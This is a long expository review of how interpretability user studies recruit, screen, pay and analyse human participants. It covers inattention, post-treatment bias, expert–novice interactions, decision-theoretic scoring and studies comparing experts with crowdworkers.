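# Recruiting and controlling human participants in interpretability user studies

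## What interpretability user studies measure and who takes part

An interpretability user study is an experiment in which researchers show people an explanation of an AI model and measure what those people then predict, decide or find. The model may label photographs, score loan applications or continue a text. Most such models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output using millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from reading those numbers why a particular loan application failed. Interpretability research, also called explainable AI or XAI, develops methods that put part of the reason into a readable form. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system "in understandable terms to a human". They did not specify which human, so researchers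 must choose whom to recruit for each user study.

### What an explanation looks like

A feature-importance list ranks the pieces of information that went into a prediction. If a model predicts a person's income, for example, occupation would be near the top and body weight near the bottom (Ma, 2024, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). Some lists, called feature attributions, also carry a sign that shows which way each feature pushed the prediction. The sign can affect how people reason about a model. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 university students to think aloud while they guessed what a model would predict, for instance about the quality of a wine. Students who saw signed scores all reasoned in much the same way, roughly adding up the positive and negative scores. Those who saw unsigned scores used three different strategies.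 One was plainly flawed, because students using it ignored the wine's actual alcohol or acidity and looked for patterns in the scores alone.

For image models, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a copy of the picture in which colour marks the pixels that mattered most to the model's answer. If a model labels a photograph "lighthouse", the colour should ideally fall on the tower and not on the sea around it. Müller (2024) points out in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* that such a map shows where the relevant evidence is in the picture but not what the model does with it.

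Other explanations concern one part of a model, such as a neuron. A neuron is a small computing unit in a neural network that outputs a high number for some inputs and a low number for the rest. A neuron description is a short phrase for what the high-scoring inputs have in common, such as "names of rivers". To test the description, researchers can give it to participants with a few sentences and ask which ones will make the number high.

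### One study from recruitment to result

After the interviews with students, Bin Rawshan and colleagues ran a larger online experiment that had most of the usual parts of a user study. They recruited crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online, through the platform Prolific. Each new participant gave consent, worked through a tutorial on the screen layout and took a comprehension check, a few questions testing whether they understood the task. The 335 people who passed continued, and another 165 did not.

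Each participant then saw a randomly assigned version of the task. One group saw only five attributes of each case, such as the alcohol and sulphates in a wine. Another saw the same attributes with signed scores beside them, and another saw unsigned scores. Some participants judged income records or patches of forest instead of wines. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the explanation, so the explanation is the only likely cause of a later difference between them.

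In each of the ten practice cases, participants guessed which of two labels the model had given. Those in the explanation groups guessed again after the scores appeared, and everyone then saw the model's actual label. In the test trials, the label stayed hidden. Participants in the explanation groups judged 18 cases with the scores on the screen and 18 without, and the whole sequence ran twice, for a total of 72 test trials. Each participant received £9, and the study took 35 minutes on average.

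An explanation effect is the difference in a measured outcome between participants who see an explanation and otherwise identical participants who do not. Here, it is the average share of test trials on which the group with explanations matched the model's label, minus the same average for the group without them. Hypothetical averages of 75% and 65% would give an effect of 10 percentage points. In the wine, income and forest tasks, the effect of signed scores was positive and larger than chance would readily produce. People who had practised with scores also kept an advantage after the scores disappeared from the screen, so they had learned something about the model and were not merely reading the answer off the bars.

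Bin Rawshan and colleagues mainly wanted to sort participants by reasoning strategy, and they weighted the random assignment so that only about one in seven received no explanations. That group had fewer than fifty people across three datasets, which is a small sample for comparing participants with and without explanations.

Four decisions in this procedure had little to do with the explanation itself: whom to recruit and how to screen, train and pay them. Other teams decide differently. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) admitted only Prolific workers with a bachelor's degree and a record of at least 98% accepted work. They also fixed their exclusion rules in advance, stating when they would leave a participant's data out of the analysis. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) placed attention checks throughout their questionnaires,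 which are items with a known answer meant to show whether a participant is reading. The loan study in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) paid £2.70 for about 18 minutes, plus a bonus for classifying loans correctly. Two teams could well test the same explanation, make these four decisions differently and report different effects.

### What the studies measure

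Participants in the wine task did forward simulation, meaning they predicted the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the true answer doesn't matter in this task. This makes the task harder to design, because a good model is usually right, and a participant who knows about dogs can name the breed in a photograph, ignore the explanation and still score well. To address this, one Mechanical Turk experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used images chosen so that the model was wrong on half of them. Someone who just names the object then scores 50%, and only a higher score suggests some understanding of the model.

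Baer and colleagues removed prior knowledge altogether by showing 200 participants randomly generated curves. Each curve had a hidden peak or valley that determined which class a simulated AI would assign, and a coloured band marked its location. When the band sat exactly on the hidden feature, participants predicted the class correctly 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Other groups saw a shifted band, and their accuracy was 62.5% when 85% of the band covered the feature, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Even in the group with exact bands, some people did very well and others hardly better than chance, with few in between. Because every group saw an explanation, these figures compare better explanations with worse ones and do not measure the effect of having an explanation at all.

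To measure decision accuracy, researchers ask participants to make a real-world judgement, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and score it against the truth rather than the model's output. Shymanski and colleagues asked participants at what age a person should start claiming Social Security, the American state pension, to collect the most in total. An online calculator supplied the correct ages. The researchers divided 189 Prolific workers into three groups of 63. One group practised with no explanations, one with useful explanations, and one with empty explanations that restated known facts. All three groups then answered ten test scenarios without help.

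Whether the useful explanations had a statistically significant advantage over no explanations depended on how the answers were scored. On years of error, the group with useful explanations clearly did better than the group with empty ones, but its lead over the group with none missed the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.07). On bonus money, which was calculated from the same answers, that lead was significant (p = 0.04). The bonus fell by a quarter of its full value for each year of error and reached zero at four years, so errors beyond four years reduced it no further.

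Whether participants judge the model or the world matters at least as much. Müller reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that compared the maps with no explanation, 55% found a benefit on at least one comparison, 30% found harm on at least one, and 70% found no difference on at least one (a single study can report all three). Benefits were less common when participants had to judge the image than when they had to judge the AI. The maps mostly helped where the AI was wrong in tasks about the AI, but where it was right in tasks about the image.

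Average accuracy can hide overreliance, which is a reason to measure overreliance separately. Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and researchers usually report it as a share of the cases the AI gets wrong. If the AI errs on ten cases and a participant accepts its answer on six of them, overreliance is 60%. Suppose an explanation makes people agree with the AI more often, whether or not the AI is right. Their accuracy rises on the cases the AI gets right and falls on the others. If the AI is right nine times in ten, average accuracy may well go up, and the explanation would look like a success in a study that reports only the average.

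Many studies also ask participants how much they trust the system or how satisfied they are with the explanation, typically on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings are easy to collect but a poor guide to the other measures. Participants in the Social Security study rated the empty explanations as satisfying as the useful ones. Baer and colleagues found that ratings were associated with accuracy only in the group whose explanations were fully correct. This is a problem outside the laboratory, where users have no way of knowing whether their explanations are fully correct. Self-reported trust is worth measuring if trust is the research question, but it cannot replace a measure of understanding.

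### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels, and most later writers have kept their names for them. One level, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no people. The researcher computes some property of the explanation, such as how few features it uses, as a proxy for quality. This is reasonable once somebody has shown that the proxy tracks what people can do, but researchers also use it when they lack the money or ethics approval for a study with people.

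Human-grounded evaluation uses real people and a simplified task. Such tasks include forward simulation, choosing the better of two explanations, and saying what would have to change in an input for the model to give another answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended this level for general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people can follow under severe time pressure. They also noted that lay participants are plentiful and that researchers don't have to pay for trained specialists' time.

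Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation in the work it is meant to support, such as doctors making diagnoses or teachers setting homework. In the strict sense, the intended users do their real task with real data. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allowed a looser version in which domain experts, people trained in the subject of the decision, do a shortened or partial task, because the experiment is then quicker and more experts are willing to join.

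Baer and colleagues argue that forward simulation, a human-grounded task, is a minimum requirement because an explanation that does not help people predict a model in a clean laboratory task is unlikely to help them make decisions in practice. This seems right, but passing the test does not show that an explanation will help in practice. Müller warns that results from tasks about the AI can differ from results on the decision itself, and Doshi-Velez and Kim listed as an open problem which features of a real task a simplified one has to preserve. Moving from human-grounded to application-grounded evaluation also usually changes both the people and the task, so when the results disagree, we cannot tell from the disagreement alone which change caused it.

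### How many papers test on people, and on whom

Most papers on explanation methods do not include a user study. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), the newest count, covers 617 explainability papers from the three main machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% included a user study, while 56% reported some test of faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the model, which researchers can compute without participants. The 11% is approximate because a language model read the papers. It agreed with the researchers on 88% of 25 spot checks, but those checks were spread over twenty different questions. The count also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

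A much lower figure, 0.7%, has also circulated. It comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), which started from 18,254 papers in a bibliographic database. Suh and colleagues read the 253 whose title or abstract mentioned something like "user evaluation" or "human experiment" and found that 128 included a test on people. This is almost certainly an undercount, because their search terms did not include "user study", and Müller, who searched full texts for the saliency-map review, found that abstracts often failed to mention user studies. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five evaluated with users. The share depends heavily on which papers are included in the total, but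 all of the estimates are well below half.

Most interpretability user studies recruit laypeople. In Müller's review, at least 61.8% of the studies used them, the majority through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Another 16.2% gave no information about their participants, and Müller presumes that these were laypeople too, which would bring the share to 78%. Domain experts took part in 8.8% of the studies (six), and AI experts, people trained in machine learning, in 5.9% (four). The remaining 7.4% used people with a technical background, such as computer-science students.

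These proportions come from research on saliency maps, which suits laypeople unusually well. More than two thirds of the studies in the review used everyday pictures that anyone can classify, and only eight used images that normally call for a specialist. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also reports a lean towards non-experts in the "vast majority" of user studies of explainable and conversational AI.

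*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 user studies that had appeared by January 2024, covering a wider range of systems, from film recommenders to medical tools. Samples ran from 3 people to 680, with a mean of 95, and 81 of the studies had fewer than 100 participants. Some of the smallest samples come from interviews, which the review counts along with experiments, but many of the experiments were probably still too small. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) calculated that it needed about 53 people in each of six groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. A study with fewer than 100 participants could not fill even two groups of that size, although designs in which each person sees several versions can work with fewer people.

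User studies report how many people took part more often than what those people knew. Only 34 of the 121 studies reviewed by Zhang and colleagues reported participants' knowledge of AI, and 57 reported their knowledge of the subject matter. Researchers who did report knowledge mostly asked participants to rate their own. Suh and colleagues found the same problem in the 128 papers they reviewed. Thirteen of those papers did not even give the number of participants, and others relied on two or three domain experts. So when two studies of similar explanations disagree, readers often cannot check whether the participants differed.

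None of these counts measures validity, though people sometimes quote them as if they did. A paper that scores a "yes" for testing on humans may have asked its participants only whether they found the method explainable. Suh and colleagues report seeing this many times. A lay sample is also not a defect in itself. Bin Rawshan and colleagues deliberately chose laypeople and unfamiliar subjects so that nobody could predict the model from prior knowledge. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) reviewed 206 papers with user studies and found that most had sampled only Western populations. They objected that most of the papers drew conclusions about people in general, not that the samples were Western.

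Whether participants have suitable expertise also depends on the claim being tested. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed studies of how far people rely on AI advice and found that in about half of them, the researchers acknowledged the limits of using laypeople on tasks outside their expertise. In *Explanation Navigator*, a study of credit-limit decisions, 71% of participants had less than moderate familiarity with AI systems, and 81% with how a credit-limit application works. They are a fairly good sample for a claim about how explanations reach ordinary applicants, but a poor one for a claim about bank staff who review such applications all day.

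## What theory predicts about participants and measured effects

Before recruiting anyone, researchers can use arithmetic to work out some of the ways participants change a result. The simplest case is a participant who doesn't read the questions.

### How careless answers shrink an effect

Suppose participants guess which of two labels a model gave, and a share r of them click at random. The random clickers are right half the time, whether or not they see an explanation. If everyone else is right with probability a, the whole group's accuracy is (1 − r)a + r/2. The r/2 is the same in the groups with and without explanations, so it cancels when researchers subtract one group's accuracy from the other's. The observed effect is therefore (1 − r) times the effect among careful participants.

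Suppose that on a task with two options, careful participants score 60% without the explanation and 68% with it, but 30% of each group click at random. The group averages become 57.0% and 62.6%, so a true effect of 8 points shrinks to 5.6. The effect shrinks by the same factor on tasks with more options, because random clicking still succeeds equally often in both groups.

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the required sample. *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared* (Lehr, 1992) gives a rule for the number of observations each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. For answers scored right or wrong, the rule is n = 16p(1 − p)/d², where p is the mean accuracy of the two groups and d is the difference between them. The 16 comes from the size the true difference must be, about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 to reach significance plus 0.84 to reach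 it 80% of the time. Squaring 2.8 and doubling the result, because both groups contribute error, gives 15.7, which rounds to 16.

Without random clickers, p is 0.64 and d is 0.08, so each group needs about 576 answers. With 30% random clickers, p falls to 0.598 and d to 0.056, and each group needs about 1,227. If researchers could accurately screen out the clickers before forming the groups, they would need to recruit only about 823 people per group, at one answer each, to get 576 careful ones. Lehr called the rule a rough approximation. It also assumes that answers are independent, but answers from the same person tend to be similar, so twenty answers from one person carry less information than one answer from each of twenty people. Most real studies therefore need more answers than the rule gives.

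Kane (2024), in *More than meets the ITT*, lists inattention first among seven reasons why a survey experiment may find no effect even when its hypothesis is correct, and cites estimates that often put the share of inattentive respondents between 15% and 40%. If 40% are inattentive, the measured effect shrinks to 60% of its size, and the sample needed to detect it nearly triples. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) ran 33 replications of 12 published survey experiments. The effects averaged 73% of their earlier size, and the researchers suggest that online respondents were paying less attention. If inattention were the whole cause, about 27% of the people who would previously have paid attention had stopped. But published effects are often overestimates, so some of the shrinkage may have had other causes.

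The factor (1 − r) is also correct only if both groups have the same share of random clickers. A long explanation could make more people give up. In an extreme case, 10% click at random without the explanation and 60% with it. The averages are then 59.0% and 57.2%, so an explanation that helps everyone who reads it appears to do harm. The harm is real for these participants, because the explanation put more of them off. But the result is weak evidence about how the explanation would affect a loan officer who has a reason to keep reading. People's effort depends partly on what they stand to gain, which is one reason researchers experiment with pay.

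### Participants who always accept the AI's answer

When the AI's answer is already on the screen, the quickest way through a study is to accept it every time. A participant who does this accepts every wrong answer, so their overreliance is 100%. If careful participants accept 40% of the AI's wrong answers and 30% of the sample accept everything, measured overreliance is 58%. If the same 30% had clicked at random instead, it would have been 43%.

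The difference between groups still shrinks. If an explanation cuts careful participants' overreliance from 40% to 30%, the measured figure falls from 58% to 51%, a drop of 7 points instead of 10. The measured level of overreliance is more misleading, because a study could report that people accepted most of the AI's errors when most of its participants did not.

A participant who accepts every AI answer out of boredom leaves the same data as one who trusts the AI completely. Average accuracy doesn't reveal the difference, because both are exactly as accurate as the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* raises the possibility that low-effort answers keep researchers from measuring real reliance at all.

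*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) partly separates the problem of following the AI too often from that of following it in the wrong cases. It measures reliance by how often a person goes with the AI when the AI's answer differs from their own. The researchers then calculate what a perfectly rational decision-maker would score if they followed the AI equally often. A person who scores below this benchmark is following the AI in the wrong cases. Someone who always follows the AI isn't choosing between cases, so they match the benchmark exactly, and any shortfall against the best possible score comes from how often they follow it. The method can therefore show that a participant followed the AI too often, but it can't show why they did.

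### Excluding people after they have seen the explanation

Careless participants harm a study so much that researchers want to remove them. Whether researchers can do this safely depends on when they check for carelessness.

Suppose a study has two groups of 100 people, and only one group sees an explanation. Each group has 50 careful people, who answer 80% of cases correctly, and 50 casual people, who answer 60% correctly. The explanation doesn't affect accuracy, so both groups average 70%. At the end, everyone takes a comprehension check, and the researchers drop those who fail. All the careful people pass. In the group without the explanation, 40 of the casual people also pass. In the group with it, only 10 do, because the session is longer and many of the casual people have lost patience by the end.

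| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Careful people who pass | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Casual people who pass | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Mean accuracy, everyone | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Mean accuracy, people who pass | 71.1% | 76.7% |

The exclusion has produced a 5.6-point effect even though the explanation does nothing. This is as large as the diluted but real effect in the earlier example. Random assignment made the two groups alike, but the exclusion then left one with a higher share of careful people.

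Statisticians call this post-treatment bias. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that it can be of any size and in either direction. In one example, some respondents were told that Donald Trump had endorsed a judge, and all respondents were then asked whether they would vote to keep her on the Colorado Supreme Court. The endorsement lowered support by 0.21 on a four-point scale. Respondents also rated how close the judge was to their own politics, but only after the endorsement had been shown. Among those who placed her close to themselves, the endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.26. It had made the judge look more conservative, so the respondents who felt close to her after hearing of it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without hearing of it. The comparison was therefore between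 two different kinds of voters.

Excluding participants who fail a manipulation check can bias the measured effect even when equal shares of each group fail. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) prove this with a small counterexample in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*. In a user-study version of it, a third of the participants always answer correctly but pass the check only if they have seen the explanation. Another third always answer wrongly and pass only if they haven't seen it. The rest always answer wrongly and pass either way. Two thirds of each group pass, and the explanation changes nobody's answers, but among those who pass, accuracy is 50% with the explanation and zero without it.

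Aronow and colleagues found a milder version of this when they repeated a survey about nuclear strikes with 2,733 Mechanical Turk workers. Nearly the same share failed the check in two of the conditions (6.4% and 7.5%), but women made up 24.9% of the failures in one and 63.7% in the other. Dropping everyone who failed also made the original survey's main finding look weaker than it was, so the bias does not always favour the researchers' hypothesis.

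Dropping or splitting participants based on something measured after the treatment used to be common, at least in political science. Montgomery and colleagues examined 75 experimental articles from three leading journals between 2012 and 2014, and about a quarter did this. How much damage it does in a typical study is less clear. *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?* (Lundmark, Krosnick and Wichgers, 2025) found that dropping people who failed checks removed 40% of the data, made effects somewhat stronger and left the experiments' conclusions unchanged. Effects strengthened the most when people were dropped for failing manipulation checks, which test whether they took in the treatment they were given. These checks necessarily come after the treatment, so some of the extra strength could be post-treatment bias.

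The best remedy is to put the check before random assignment, so that the explanation can't influence who passes and the groups stay alike. The estimate is then fair, but only for the narrower population of people who would pass the check. The other remedy is to analyse everyone who was randomised, whatever they did afterwards, which statisticians call an intention-to-treat analysis. In the example above, this correctly shows no effect. However, it includes careless participants, who still dilute any real effect. Researchers can combine the two remedies by screening first and then analysing everyone they assigned to a group.

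Researchers who have already collected their data and have only a late check can calculate bounds on the effect. Aronow and colleagues give a formula for the highest and lowest possible averages among people who would pass in every condition. In the example, at least 50 of every 100 people would pass with or without the explanation. If the researchers knew each person's accuracy exactly, the formula would put the effect for these people between −4 and +16 points. That range includes the true effect, zero, but is too wide to be very useful.

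### Averages over novices and experts

Even when every participant pays attention, the average effect can be misleading if an explanation affects different people differently. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the size of the effect depends on another variable, such as expertise. Suppose an explanation raises novices' accuracy by 10 points and lowers experts' by 10. A sample with equal numbers of each would show no average effect, and one with four novices per expert would show an average gain of 6 points. Both averages are correct for their samples, but neither matches the effect on novices or on experts.

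Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023) point out in *Causal quartets* that an average effect "depends on who is being averaged over". They plot eight different patterns of effects that all average 0.1. In one, everyone gains equally. In another, a few people gain a lot and most gain nothing. A third shows no effect below some threshold of preparedness, and a fourth has a "sweet spot" in the middle, as with a drug that the healthiest patients don't need and the sickest are too ill to benefit from. A drug that raises survival by 25 percentage points may save 250 people in every 1,000, or it may save 350 and kill 100.

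Theory also gives reasons to expect a sweet spot for explanations. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that people can check an AI's answer through its explanation only if they know enough about the task to recognise a good solution. For example, almost anyone can see whether a path through a maze crosses a wall, but a saliency map over a prostate scan is not much help to someone who doesn't know where the prostate is.

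*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) makes this argument more formally. It proves that explanations cannot improve people's understanding of the task, or help them see where the model goes wrong, unless we assume something about their prior intuitions. Explanations can still help people understand what the model will do. This is a reason to be more confident in using laypeople as participants for forward simulation than for real decisions. It also fits Müller's finding that saliency maps helped less often when participants had to judge the image rather than the AI.

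Too much knowledge, on the other hand, can make an explanation redundant. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal agent who has the model's input and prediction and knows how both relate to the truth. They prove that an explanation adds nothing to this agent's expected performance, because it is computed from the same input and prediction and so contains no new information. People who do benefit from an explanation must therefore have missed some of the information in the input. A radiologist who already reads scans very well has less to gain than a medical student.

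These results suggest that an explanation may not help novices because they can't use it, and may not help experts because they don't need it. They don't show where between the two the benefit is greatest. A rough parallel in research on teaching is the expertise reversal effect, in which the method that works better for beginners works no better, or works worse, for advanced students. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a meta-analysis of this effect, covering 60 studies and almost 6,000 participants, which supports the idea that students who know little gain more from extra help. But lessons are meant to teach, whereas many explanations of AI models are only meant to help with the case at hand.

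Gelman and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, testing for an interaction takes 16 times the sample needed to test for the average effect. Splitting a sample equally between novices and experts and comparing the effect in the two halves doubles the standard error, so the sample must quadruple to compensate. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, which is a plausible guess, the sample must quadruple again. The 576 answers per group in the earlier example would become 9,216. A complete reversal, such as +10 points for novices and −10 for experts, would be much easier to detect. But a small study that finds "no significant difference" between experts and novices has usually not shown that they respond alike.

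Researchers also have to decide when to ask about expertise. Blackwell et al. say that asking about any characteristic of this kind beforehand may prime participants to think about the topic differently, while asking afterwards risks post-treatment bias. For example, someone who has just struggled with a confusing explanation may well rate their knowledge of AI lower than they would have before seeing it. Questions about facts that an explanation can't change, such as years of medical training, are safer than self-ratings.

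### What participants must know before anyone can call them biased

What participants know also depends on what researchers tell them. Many studies conclude that people relied on an AI too much or too little, which implies that they could have done better with the information they had. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that this conclusion makes sense only if participants faced a well-defined decision problem.

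In their definition, a decision problem has a set of possible states of the world, one of which is true but unknown when the person decides. The person sees a signal, which is information about the state, and chooses from a set of actions. A scoring rule assigns points or dollars to each combination of action and state. How often each signal appears with each state must also be known. A rational agent can then work out how probable each state is after seeing the signal and choose the action with the highest expected score. Researchers can judge participants against that choice.

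Hullman and colleagues use the example of booking a flight. The state is whether the flight will be late, the signal is a description of the flight with an AI's prediction, and the actions are to book or not to book. One possible scoring rule, in dollars, is this:

| | Flight on time | Flight late |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Don't book | −0.50 | +0.80 |

Under this rule, booking is the better choice only if the chance of a delay is below about 36%. If the chance is 40%, booking loses 10 cents on average and not booking gains 2 cents. If both kinds of mistake cost 50 cents instead, the cut-off moves to 50%, and the participant should book at 40%. The right choice therefore depends on the rule, and participants who don't know the rule have to guess which mistakes matter more. If the researchers then find "bias", it may only be that participants weighed the mistakes differently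 from them.

The participant also needs some idea of how often flights are late, because the AI's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether to heed a warning. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, both for late flights and for punctual ones. If 10 flights in 100 are late, the AI will correctly flag 8 of them and wrongly flag 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of its 26 warnings, or 31%, are right, and the participant should book despite a warning under either scoring rule. If half of all flights are late, 80% of the warnings are right and the participant should heed them.

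Hullman and colleagues want researchers to score a decision by what the participant could have known, because a good decision can still turn out badly. Researchers instead score overreliance against the truth. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, and participants cannot tell which answers are wrong. Their best strategy is to accept every answer. They will then accept all the wrong ones, so their overreliance will be 100% even though they made no error of judgement.

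When participants have enough information, researchers can ask what reduced their performance. Hullman and colleagues list four possible causes. People may start with the wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the signal, revise their beliefs badly in response, or choose the wrong action for what they believe. The last of these includes lapses from tiredness or inattention. Participants may also have misunderstood the task, so any test for a particular kind of loss also tests whether they understood the instructions. Training and comprehension checks can reduce this problem.

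To see how often experiments meet the standard, Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Seven concerned perceptions or matters of taste, such as music recommendations, where there is no right decision. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, and 3 of those did so only in some conditions. Twenty-five did not, and 4 described their procedure too vaguely to tell.

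Pay was also often inconsistent with the analysis. Only 7 of the 39 studies scored answers by the rule they used to reward participants, and 14 paid everyone a flat amount. Some studies told participants how accurate the AI was, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different. The review is fairly small, its studies are at least five years old, and two of its authors split the coding, discussing only the difficult cases together. Still, the shortfall is so large that a few coding mistakes would hardly change the conclusion.

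These failings do not invalidate the randomisation. If people with an explanation follow wrong advice more often than people without one, the explanation caused the difference, but researchers cannot conclude that either group decided badly.

Hullman and colleagues answer the objection that people are not rational agents by saying that they don't expect them to be. They use the rational agent as a fixed point from which to measure, and think researchers who prefer another standard should justify it equally carefully. Another objection to the framework is that participants may ignore small payments, so telling them the scoring rule changes nothing. Theory predicts this when the signals are worth little, because people who ignore them then earn almost as much as people who study them. Researchers can calculate the value of the signals before they recruit anyone. Guo and colleagues did so for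 a medical task based on chest X-rays and other patient data. They found that an ideal agent who used the data would score about 25% more than one who knew only how common the disease was, which leaves room for an explanation to help.

Hullman and colleagues add that their argument is about what a study can establish, whether or not money changes behaviour. This is only partly satisfying, because if participants ignore the payment and pursue a goal of their own, such as finishing quickly, researchers still don't know which problem the participants were solving. But a stated scoring rule at least gives all participants the same goal.

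Exploratory research is different because it often aims to learn what people value and how they understand a task. Hullman and colleagues accept this and ask only that such studies not judge how well people made decisions. They are less sympathetic to the idea that vague instructions make an experiment more realistic. In real life, people have goals and know something about their circumstances, which vague instructions don't provide.

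The most important objection for recruitment is that domain experts don't need to be told how common delays, tumours or frauds are, because they already know. Hullman and colleagues answer that the study would then partly test whether the experts' prior knowledge matches the researchers' data. They suggest recording each person's own judgement before showing the AI's answer, and treating the task as a choice between the two. Telling participants how common each outcome is in the study would also help. A fraud analyst who has learned at work that perhaps one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent will probably do badly in an experiment where half are, and a crowdworker without that experience may well do better.

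## Experiments that give the same explanations to different groups

Running one experiment on two kinds of people, such as experts and laypeople, is the most direct way to learn whether the choice of participants changes an explanation's effect. This requires four averages: experts with and without the explanation, and laypeople with and without it. Subtracting within each group gives two explanation effects, and the difference between them is the interaction. Few experiments report all four averages, so it helps to check what each one compared.

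Even in a complete experiment of this kind, researchers can randomly assign explanations but not expertise. Experts may also be older, better paid or more interested in the study than laypeople, and any of these could explain why they respond differently.

### Predicting what activates part of a vision network

An early comparison found that expertise made little difference. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict the behaviour of Inception V1, a neural network that labels photographs. The network contains many feature maps, each a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern, such as stripes or dogs' faces, in different parts of a picture.

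In each trial, participants had to choose which of two photographs activated a particular feature map more strongly. One activated it very strongly and the other very weakly. The explanation was a set of reference images at the sides of the screen, usually nine that activated the feature map strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The references were natural photographs in some trials and synthetic images, also called feature visualisations, in others. A computer makes the synthetic images by adjusting pixels step by step until the feature map responds as strongly (or as weakly) as possible.

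The ten participants in the first experiment all knew about networks of this type. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with natural ones. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so both kinds of image improved it greatly.

A second experiment compared 10 experts with 13 laypeople. Borowski and colleagues had expected expertise to matter, but the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.44), and both did better with natural images. They concluded that later studies might not need experts and could recruit more laypeople instead.

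This is plausible, because the task is mostly visual matching. The first author also explained the task to every participant in person, and told the laypeople about a computer program's "favourite images" instead of activations. Someone who has never heard of a neural network can still look for what those images have in common. Explanations that rely on machine learning vocabulary might well produce a larger difference between the two groups.

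The second experiment had no trials without reference images, so it could not measure how much these explanations helped laypeople. It compared the groups' accuracy and showed that the same kind of image helped each group more.

### What a p-value of 0.44 leaves open

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups do not differ. A value of 0.44 means the data are consistent with no difference, but they may be equally consistent with a moderate one, especially when the groups are small.

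The published error margins give a rough idea of how large that difference could be. With synthetic images and the full set of references, the 23 people in the second experiment averaged 72%, and two standard errors were 4 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 9.6 points for individual scores. The difference between 10 experts and 13 laypeople would then have a standard error of about 4 points, and its 95% confidence interval would extend more than 8 points in each direction. Even if both groups had scored the same, a true gap of 8 points would have remained possible, which is nearly as large as the 10-point gap between synthetic and natural images in the first experiment. The test that gave p = 0.44 was probably more precise, because each person also did other versions of the task, but 23 people are still too few to rule out a moderate difference.

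Researchers who want to show that two groups are practically equal can use an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they state the largest difference they would consider negligible, such as 5 points. Afterwards, they check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference between the groups lies within that margin. With the spread of scores above, a study of two truly equal groups would need about 63 people in each to have an 80% chance of passing the test.

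The distinction matters in practice because researchers use results like this one to decide whom to recruit. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) gave the lack of a significant difference between experts and laypeople as one reason for moving their next experiments to Mechanical Turk.

### From the laboratory to Mechanical Turk

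Zimmermann and colleagues first checked whether crowdworkers would reproduce the laboratory finding that natural images help more than synthetic ones. They recruited 130 people per condition, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one in the laboratory. Each person saw only one kind of reference image and completed nine main trials.

The crowdworkers scored 84% with natural images and 65% with synthetic ones. Natural images had also led to higher scores in the laboratory, but the crowdworkers' 19-point gap was about twice as large. Zimmermann and colleagues took the replication as a sign that the setting does not influence the outcome of this task. Their conclusion is fair about which images led to higher scores, but not about the size of the gap.

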